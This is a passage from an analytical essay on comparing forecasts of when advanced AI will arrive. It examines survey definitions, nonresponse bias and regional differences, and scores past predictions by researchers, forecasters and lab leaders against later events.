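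The result still isn't fully comparable with the ESPAI figure. Grace and colleagues counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so 2047 includes people who doubt that HLMI will ever come. But it also assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science, and the survey has no figure for how likely respondents thought that was. LEAP's experts had to allow for wars and other disasters, which may partly explain why they gave a later date for a milestone that leaves out physical work.

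### Why a yes-or-no question gives no gap in years

Among Anthropic staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These percentages don't show how far before or after 2030 people expect AI to reach that ability.

To turn the shares into a gap in years, we would have to know how widely opinions vary within each group. If each group's expected dates follow a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, the middle of the staff curve is 1.34 standard deviations before the end of 2030, because 91% of staff expect a date before then. The share for the public is 39%, which puts the middle of their curve 0.28 standard deviations after the end of 2030, so the groups are 1.62 standard deviations apart. The same shares therefore fit a gap of about five years if the standard deviation is three years, and about 32 years if it is 20.

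Asking the staff about a second year would help, because answers about two years are enough to estimate both the middle and the width of a bell curve. Half of the public sample was asked about 2027 instead of 2030, but the staff were asked only about 2030. Until someone asks them about another year, the 52-point gap should be reported in points rather than converted into years.

### A checklist for comparing two timelines

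Few pairs of published figures will pass every check below. If a pair fails one and the sources don't give enough information to correct for it, reporting a range for the gap, or both figures with their definitions, is better than reporting a single number for the gap.

| Check | What to do | How much it changed the answer in a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Read both full definitions, including footnotes. Look for physical work, cost limits and words such as "almost". | 69 years between HLMI and FAOL |
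| Probability | Compare 50% years with 50% years. If a speaker gave no probability, try the other group's 10% year too. | 20 years between the 10% and 50% years for HLMI |
| Form of question | Find out whether people supplied a year or a probability, and use the matching half of the data if there is one. | 17 years for HLMI |
| Date of forecast | Use when people answered, not when the results came out. | 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys |
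| Condition | Multiply by the chance of the condition, using individual answers if possible. | About 7 years for LEAP's AGI median |
| Calculation | Check whether the figure is the median of people's answers or the point where an averaged curve reaches 50%. | 3 years for HLMI |
| Subject of the forecast | Check whether people gave their own probability or predicted what others would say. | A prediction of 23% could mean a probability of 4% or 33% |
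| Unit | Leave yes-or-no results in percentage points unless the same people also answered about another year. | A gap of 52 points could mean 5 years or 32 |

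## Checking who was asked, who answered and where they work

Two surveys with identical wording can still produce different results because different people answered them. Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people who could receive an invitation.

ESPAI surveys only people who published at chosen venues in the previous year, so it misses lab employees who didn't. Frontier labs keep much of their work private, and the engineers who train the largest models may be among the least likely to be invited. A higher response rate would not fix this, because people who aren't invited can't answer. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry (some presumably counted as both).

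Research field seems to matter less. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of experts almost the same question about HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares the results, and the medians span only eight years: 2065 for Walsh's roboticists, 2061 for his AI experts and 2057 for the machine-learning authors in the 2016 ESPAI. (The 2057 is presumably the middle respondent's answer, since the averaged curve gave 2061.)

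### What the nonresponse tests can detect

About 85% of the authors whom Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 did not answer, which is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

But a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. The size of the bias depends on how much the people who answered differ from those who didn't:

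bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Here r is the response rate. At 15%, the published figure is off by 85% of any difference between respondents and non-respondents. Suppose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and non-respondents would have given it 40%. The average for everyone would be 41.5%, so the survey's figure would be 8.5 points too high.

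The 2016 survey team looked for differences between authors who responded and those who did not. They used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to gather facts about 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen non-respondents.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
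| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |

The regional differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and they would barely affect the average. Even if people from Asia gave probabilities 30 percentage points higher than everyone else, underrepresenting them by four percentage points would lower the average by only about one point.

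The other differences are too large to be due to chance. Respondents were newer to the field, had fewer citations and were less often women. These differences probably had little effect on the HLMI date, because none of those traits predicted a person's forecast. However, the team could only check this among people who replied, and senior researchers who didn't reply may think differently from those who did.

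Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, with no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023.

All these tests rely on traits that an outsider can look up, which don't include opinions about AI. The next table describes an imaginary survey with ESPAI's response rate, in which a fifth of the authors are enthusiasts.

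| | Share of authors | Response rate | Share of replies | Chance they give HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 11.25% | 60% | 30% |

The average is 40% across all authors but 50% across replies. If enthusiasts are equally common among men and women, in every country and at every career stage, each of those groups will have a response rate of 15%, and the tests would not detect that the survey's average was ten percentage points too high.

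The main objection to ESPAI's sample, which the 2016 team raised themselves, is that researchers with strong views may be more likely to fill out a survey about the future of AI. Payment and a vague invitation should reduce this problem. Grace and colleagues also point out that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. If those people gave HLMI a probability 30 points higher than everyone else, removing them would lower the average by 2.3 points.

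That is good evidence against the suspicion that activists dominated the survey, but it is less convincing about people with a milder interest. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and another 31% said "a lot". If the 2023 figure also counts only the top answer, the number of respondents with a fairly strong interest could be several times larger.

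The 2023 payment pilot allows a better test, because more people replied when offered payment. If the paid group's forecasts matched the unpaid group's, that would suggest reluctant authors hold similar views to willing ones. But each group had only about a thousand authors, so the comparison would rest on perhaps 150 replies per group, and fewer for HLMI, which is enough to detect only a large bias.

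### Who joins a panel and who stays

LEAP's experts agree to answer long surveys repeatedly, a much bigger commitment than ESPAI requires. Nonresponse could therefore have a stronger effect on who takes part in LEAP.

Employees of leading labs made up 18% of the original list and 8% of those who replied. Their response rate, relative to everyone else's, was therefore

(0.08 / 0.18) / (0.92 / 0.82) ≈ 0.40

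so lab staff were only about 40% as likely to join. Perhaps $2,000 a year means less to a lab engineer than to a researcher at a think tank, or perhaps lab staff had less time or worried about what their employer would think. The institute's weighting corrects their number but not their views. If the engineers who expect AGI in two years were also the ones too busy to join, the weighting just counts their calmer colleagues twice. LEAP would then make lab staff look more like other experts than they are.

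Selection among the other experts could have a similar effect. An economist who agrees to spend hours forecasting AI is probably more interested in AI than most economists are. If the same is true of policy researchers and computer scientists, the groups on the panel will differ less than the professions they come from. The small differences between LEAP's categories are therefore good evidence about people who join such panels, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

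Dropout seems to be a smaller problem so far. LEAP's second wave, in summer 2025, had 277 experts, and the scenario question in early 2026 had 231.

| | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry professionals and policy researchers | 154 | 126 | −18% |
| Computer scientists | 63 | 51 | −19% |
| Economists | 60 | 54 | −10% |

The first two groups shrank by almost the same proportion, so unequal dropout probably didn't create the difference between their forecasts. But these are only head counts, so some panelists may have skipped one survey and come back for the next. The first row also combines industry professionals with policy researchers, and it could include a large loss of the former and a small loss of the latter.

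The best protection against changes in who answers is to follow the same people over time, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it compared ratings of AI's impact in 2025 and 2026. The institute also collects panelists' written reasons for their forecasts, which could show whether the people who left had reasoned differently from those who stayed. But someone who has spent a year answering questions about AI has thought about it more than their colleagues have, and may no longer be typical of them.

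### Worst-case bounds for the Anthropic poll

Anthropic's poll reached every department, so its sampling frame is close to ideal for studying one company's staff. But most employees seem not to have answered.

Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives a headcount of roughly 5,000 from around June 2026. With 1,334 replies, that implies a response rate of about 27%.

Let r be the response rate, and let q be the unknown share of silent employees who expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The share among all employees is

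true share = 0.91 × r + q × (1 − r)

The true share is 0.91r if none of the employees who didn't respond expect it (q = 0), and 0.91r + (1 − r) if all of them do (q = 1). With a response rate of 27%, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 98%.

The company may have had more or fewer people in August, so the table repeats the calculation for other headcounts. Readers can put a firmer number into the formula if they have one, such as the headcount that companies normally state when they apply to go public.

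| Headcount | Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share | Share of silent employees needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 33% | 30% | 97% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 27% | 24% | 98% | 35% |
| 7,000 | 19% | 17% | 98% | 40% |

These bounds are very wide because they allow for everyone at the company who ignored the poll disagreeing with nearly everyone who answered it. Very few voluntary surveys would have narrow bounds under this method. For example, ESPAI's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

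The last column is more useful. If Anthropic has 5,000 employees, a majority of the whole staff expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 as long as at least 35% of the employees who didn't respond do. Among US adults with an opinion, 39% expect one. So even if the employees who didn't respond were only as optimistic as those adults, about 53% of the staff would still expect such a discovery. People who chose to work at an AI company are unlikely to be more skeptical than the general public.

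Most of the staff probably expect the discovery, but the exact figure of 91% is much less certain. If 70% of the employees who didn't answer expect it, the true share is 76%, and the gap with the public falls from 52 percentage points to 37.

Skipped questions add a little more uncertainty. Sacher and colleagues could calculate a growth forecast for only 1,093 of the 1,334 employees, presumably because the rest skipped at least one question. If only 1,093 people answered the question about discoveries, the lower bound falls from 24% to 20%.

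### Would staff tell their employer what they think?

The bounds assume that the employees who answered reported their real beliefs. Their employer ran the poll, so some may have adjusted their answers toward what they thought the company wanted to hear.

They also had money at stake. The company had confirmed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing about ten weeks before the poll, and Freedman wrote in *Anthropic files for IPO* that going public could make many employees very wealthy. Employees who own ordinary shares or options would gain if investors believed that AI was about to become far more capable. The special Class E shares that employees are due to receive would not add to this wealth, because they carry limited votes and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). People who stand to get rich if AI advances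 quickly may find it easier to believe that it will. This is a more realistic worry than deliberate lying, because one answer among 1,334 can't move a share price.

Privacy concerns could also push the answers either way. An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, started by asking for the respondent's name. People who think a manager might read their answers may hesitate to say that the company is wrong about the future. They may also hesitate to say that AI will soon be able to do most of their job, although over half the staff in the August poll said this.

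The answers don't look much like an attempt to promote the company's products. Staff trying to do that would presumably exaggerate what AI can do today, but staff and the public broadly agree about that. Most employees also forecast unemployment above 12%, which is unlikely to make people like the products. The unemployment forecast is weaker evidence, because Anthropic often warns about the effects of its own technology and loyal employees might repeat those warnings.

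Some evidence also supports what staff say about their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. This is Anthropic's own research too, but it uses records of work instead of opinions. It makes the large time savings that staff report more believable, though it can't show that their forecasts for 2030 are sincere.

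Pollsters have a method for questions that people may be afraid to answer honestly. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "no" whatever they think, and the rest answer truthfully. Skeptics can safely say "no", because nobody can tell whether a "no" is someone's real view or the result of the toss. About half of those whose honest answer is "yes" will say so, so doubling the share of "yes" answers gives an estimate of the true share. If 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, about 45.5% would say "yes". With 1,334 replies, the estimate would be accurate to within about five points. An estimate of 70% would be strong evidence that staff had not been fully honest in their earlier answers.

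### Large differences between regions

The best regional evidence comes from ESPAI, and it doesn't fit well with the common idea that short timelines are a San Francisco belief. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the city.

In 2016, respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. By country, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The 44-year gap between the two regions is more than twice the gap between Amodei and the published researchers. It is also the opposite of what a San Francisco effect would suggest, since the North Americans expected HLMI last.

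The 2016 team also checked whether other traits could explain the difference. They used a regression to hold gender, seniority, number of citations and the form of the question constant. Respondents with a first degree from North America expected a wait about 2.9 times as long as those with a first degree from Asia (uncertainty range about 1.9 to 4.3). For Europe the estimate was 1.7 times.

The difference does not hold for every kind of automation. The next table gives the forecast number of years from 2016 until each job has a 50% chance of being automatable.

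| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Respondents from different regions gave nearly the same date for the automation of truck driving, and the Europeans gave the earliest date for AI research. The Asian group also expected every occupation to be automated slightly before AI research, which is impossible if AI research is an occupation. These are forecasts about a distant future from fairly small groups, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

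However, Grace and colleagues found that in both 2022 and 2023, people with a first degree from Asia still expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America, and nobody seems to know why.

"Region" in these results means where someone studied as an undergraduate, which the 2016 team used as a stand-in for country of origin. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in San Francisco counts as Asian, so the results can't show what people who live in San Francisco think.

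They do suggest another explanation for part of any gap between labs and the wider field. Suppose 30% of the researchers in a survey studied in Asia and 70% in North America, while at one lab 60% studied in Asia and 40% in North America. Everyone holds the typical 2016 view for the region where they studied. On the curve used earlier for Ben and Chloe, the survey's combined median is about 55 years away and the lab's is about 42. Lab staff would seem to expect HLMI more than 13 years sooner, even though working there had changed nobody's mind. A careful comparison would therefore need data on where people studied as well as where they work.

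### Employer or city?

There is good evidence that people outside San Francisco also give early dates. Legg and Hassabis, two founders of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, gave medians of 2028 and 2030. Conjecture's staff, also in London, mostly answered 2030 or 2035.

The older surveys of conference attendees support the same conclusion. Müller and Bostrom got their earliest median from attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three conferences in Stockholm and Prague, thousands of miles from California.

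That doesn't prove the city has no effect. People in San Francisco may talk to lab staff at parties, share houses with them and hear rumors about unreleased models. To measure such an effect, we would need to compare four groups.

| | At a frontier lab | Not at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic's staff, many of whom presumably work there | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere, with no separate figures |
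| Other places | Two leaders of Google DeepMind, but no poll of its staff | Probably most of ESPAI's respondents |

Only two of the four cells contain a large survey, and those two differ in both employer and city. Comparing Anthropic's staff with ESPAI's respondents could therefore measure only the combined effect of working at a lab and living in the Bay Area, even if both groups had answered the same question. If Anthropic's staff expected advanced AI ten years sooner, eight of those years could be due to the employer and two to the city, or the reverse.

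Surveying either of the missing groups would separate the two effects. Comparing Google DeepMind's London staff with other researchers in London would give L, and comparing Berkeley academics with academics elsewhere would give C. This assumes that the two effects add together. If living near other lab staff matters only to people who work at a lab, separating the effects would require data from all four groups. No survey of Bay Area researchers' timelines seems to exist.

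I would guess that the employer matters more than the city, though that survey would be much better evidence. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were producing so much that a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read what their own agents wrote. Anthropic employees in other cities presumably have much the same experience, while a professor in Berkeley, a few miles from the company's headquarters, probably doesn't. If seeing AI do this much work makes people expect faster progress, expectations should differ more by employer than by city.

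Polling staff at Chinese labs would be an even better test, because companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train leading models far from San Francisco and its social life. No comparable poll of their staff seems to be public. Such a poll would need to compare their answers with those of Chinese academics, not American ones. Researchers from China already gave much earlier dates than Americans in 2016, so early dates at a Chinese lab would be weak evidence about the effect of working there.

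ESPAI's organizers could probably fill in part of the table, because the affiliations that could identify lab staff among the respondents usually show a city too. Outsiders can't do this because the public data is anonymized.

A lab with several offices could do even better by comparing its own staff across cities, since they all have the same employer. Anthropic's earlier questionnaire asked for each person's team, their mix of research and engineering, and when they joined. A new timeline poll would need to ask those questions again, and also which office people work in and where they took their first degree. Without the question about degrees, if one office had many people who graduated in Asia, the lab could wrongly attribute their early dates to the city.

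## Checking forecasts against what has happened

Comparing groups shows how far apart their forecasts are, but to learn which group is right, we have to check those forecasts against events. Nobody can yet score forecasts of HLMI and AGI, but many smaller forecasts can already be checked, on subjects from benchmark scores to mathematical proofs.

Lab staff have almost no public forecasting record to check, because the one large poll of them asked about 2030. Published researchers and lab leaders do have records, as do hobbyist and professional forecasters, who usually give probabilities and expect their forecasts to be scored.

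### What forecasters expect

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the harder one, and its definition of AGI includes robotics. The other covers a "weak" AGI that has to do less. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 80,000 Hours and Metaculus.

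| Date of forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 2031 |
| October 2025 | No figure | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | No figure | 2033 |

Most of the movement came before 2023. During 2025, the median date for the harder question shifted two years further into the future. The February 2026 figure predates this autumn's advances in mathematics, so it may be out of date. Anyone can join Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AI questions attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

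In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also forecast when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and an Atari game. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

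| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | System passes the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI specialists only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The last row is based on five people for the Bostrom question and nine for the tests. Even the first row covers only about 30 of the 80 superforecasters, because participants did not all answer the same questions. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 20.5% for 2050 in the table. The later survey used a stricter definition, which may explain the drop. The superforecasters who had answered the AI questions may also have been those who took AGI most seriously.

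The tournament's definition includes an Atari game where the Metaculus one has robotics, which probably makes the tournament's easier to meet, although 80,000 Hours describes the two as the same. The superforecasters forecast 2060 for the tournament's version at a time when Metaculus users forecast 2040 for the harder one, so the two groups were probably more than 20 years apart.

Skilled forecasters can still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In January 2023, Samotsvety, another team of highly accurate forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Its definition was different, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but the gap between 31% and 1% is still large. Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on AI than the forecasters who gave 1%, and 80,000 Hours thinks they were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI was important.

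The AI Futures Project, a small organization that studies AI timelines, is the most self-selected group. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

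On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development down. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

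Their main reason was an estimate by METR, the organization behind the task-length benchmark, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They acknowledged that they had badly underestimated progress.

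The update also shows that forecasters and labs don't form their views independently. The labs have the best evidence about AI's effect on AI research. When outside forecasters change their minds because of what a lab has disclosed, their agreement with the lab's staff is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Published researchers have usually been too slow

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked published researchers' forecasts for 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey and judged them "just right" overall. Yet the journalist Kelsey Piper, who helped to draft a review of the same period, found that language models surprised researchers, superforecasters and nearly everyone else in 2022 and 2023. These judgments can both be correct, because milestones reached early and late cancel out in an average of 32. AI learned to write high school essays, for example, while it still could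 not fold laundry.

Forecasting errors about language and reasoning matter more for HLMI timelines if those are the abilities that lead to HLMI. In the 2022 survey, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later, the forecast was 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024, one or two years after the 2022 survey rather than five.

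The researchers' forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Clay Mathematics Institute named those seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. AI then helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

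A median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a result by September 2026, using the same simple curve as for Ben and Chloe. A forecaster with that median should be surprised by a result that early, though events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

Those answers come from the 2024 round of ESPAI, which AI Impacts seems to have published in September 2026. The October 2023 answers are therefore no longer the latest published, and anyone quoting 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI should check the 2024 figure first.

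### A one-in-five chance that came true within about a year

LEAP's experts did better on the same subject, though they had more recent information. In August and September 2025, their median forecasts were a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the square of the distance between the probability and what happened:

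score = (p − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 20% forecast for 2030 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least that probability for 2030. Another quarter gave 10% or less, which scores at least 0.81.

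One event can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because one in five events with a 20% chance should happen. It also can't show which group knows best, because computer scientists, industry professionals, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. The difference between high and low forecasts lay in the reasoning behind them. Many optimists cited AI's successes in mathematics contests. Skeptics replied that contest problems can be solved with known methods in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

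Some skeptics doubted that the question could be settled by 2027 or 2030 even if AI found a proof, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't show that someone who said 5% for this reason was wrong about AI's abilities.

### Forecasts for the year ahead

The clearest results come from questions about the next year or so. In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 how far AI would advance by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers.

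| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
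| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the hacking forecast was off by as much as 20 points. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the table suggests, because about two thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on that benchmark.

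The respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low, partly because the organizers had given them a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that tripling an up-to-date starting point of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Their forecasts of public attention were too high, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

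These forecasters were not typical AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, which is roughly in line with timelines at AI labs. They got near-term technical progress about right but underestimated how quickly AI companies would grow.

LEAP's panel, which was more carefully chosen, underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025, Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the newsletter readers, surveyed about eight months earlier, had expected for the end of 2025. The two surveys may have counted scores slightly differently, but that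 could hardly explain such a large error.

The panel's coding forecast was also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

In spring 2026 the institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast, and the increase from 1.5 hours was most of what the other two groups expected for the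 whole year. Todd had forecast six hours and judged in October that this was on track.

The 2022 tournament fits the same pattern. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored its near-term forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including that one, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

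These errors have not always been in the same direction for every kind of question. An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters underestimated revenue too. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

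Of the forecasts in this record that gave a clearly too early date, Metaculus's had the longest horizon. Its 2023 median for weak AGI was January 2026, and the question was still unresolved that September. This may be partly because a single system has to pass every test in the definition, and companies have little reason to run one through all of them.

### Hits and misses among lab leaders

Most of the leaders' forecasts in the earlier table are for dates still in the future. The next table lists those that have come due or soon will, along with some narrower predictions. Several of the verdicts come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks well-known predictions.

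| Who | Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | First AI agents "may" join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind will solve a Millennium problem with mathematicians | January 2025 | About mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
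| Dario Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI | An AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

Musk made two forecasts about a year apart, and both put the machine about a year away. That is a bad sign, although anyone who repeats that forecast every year will eventually be right.

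Amodei's prediction about code was wrong for the world as a whole but closer to the truth inside Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by August 2026, eleven months after the deadline. Amodei may have generalized from what was happening at the company, and its staff could do the same in their forecasts.

LEAP's respondents cited a January 2025 remark by Hassabis that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". A rival solved the problem, Navier–Stokes, about two months after the end of that period. Hassabis was wrong about Google DeepMind, but his timing for AI was far closer than the published researchers' forecast of 2054.

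The Ledger and Todd give opposite impressions of this record. Of the five predictions the Ledger has settled, one came true (that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025), and the other four failed because they were too early. Todd finds that lab leaders were the most accurate group, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

The Ledger and Todd differ mainly because they use different rules. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a month late as a miss, while Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. It is a tiny sample of famous remarks, and only one of its four misses came from outside the labs, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would overtake radiologists within five years.

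Todd's rule also has a weakness. When something arrives earlier than forecast, we know how wrong the forecast was, but while it is overdue, we can't yet know the full error. Musk's first forecast is now eleven months late, and it could end up one year late or thirty. An average that includes only the predictions that eventually came true will therefore make leaders look more accurate than they are.

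Applying the rule to AGI would be risky, because Todd derived the factor of three from much narrower abilities. Amodei's remark of January 2025 implied a date no later than the end of 2027, nearly three years away. If the rule did hold, and things took between one and three times as long as leaders say, the date would fall between late 2027 and late 2033.

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to grade, because its authors filled it with numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared those numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI takes over research between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

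21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it becomes August 2027 to December 2028. This grading is by the scenario's own authors, who chose which numbers to combine, and it assumes a constant pace. Even so, it shows what lab leaders could do if they published intermediate forecasts along with their dates.

### Predictions that nobody can score

OpenAI's target of having an AI as good as a research intern has passed its due date, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met it. In the month the target was due, OpenAI's AI solved a problem that had defeated the world's best mathematicians, which no intern could do. However, an intern can also keep a small project going for a summer and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and OpenAI did not say which of these abilities the target required.

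The same problem affects the annual *State of AI Report*, whose 2026 edition ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so its publisher will have nothing to grade the prediction against in a year's time. The publisher does grade the report's past predictions. Of the ten for the previous year, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it required every condition of a prediction to hold.

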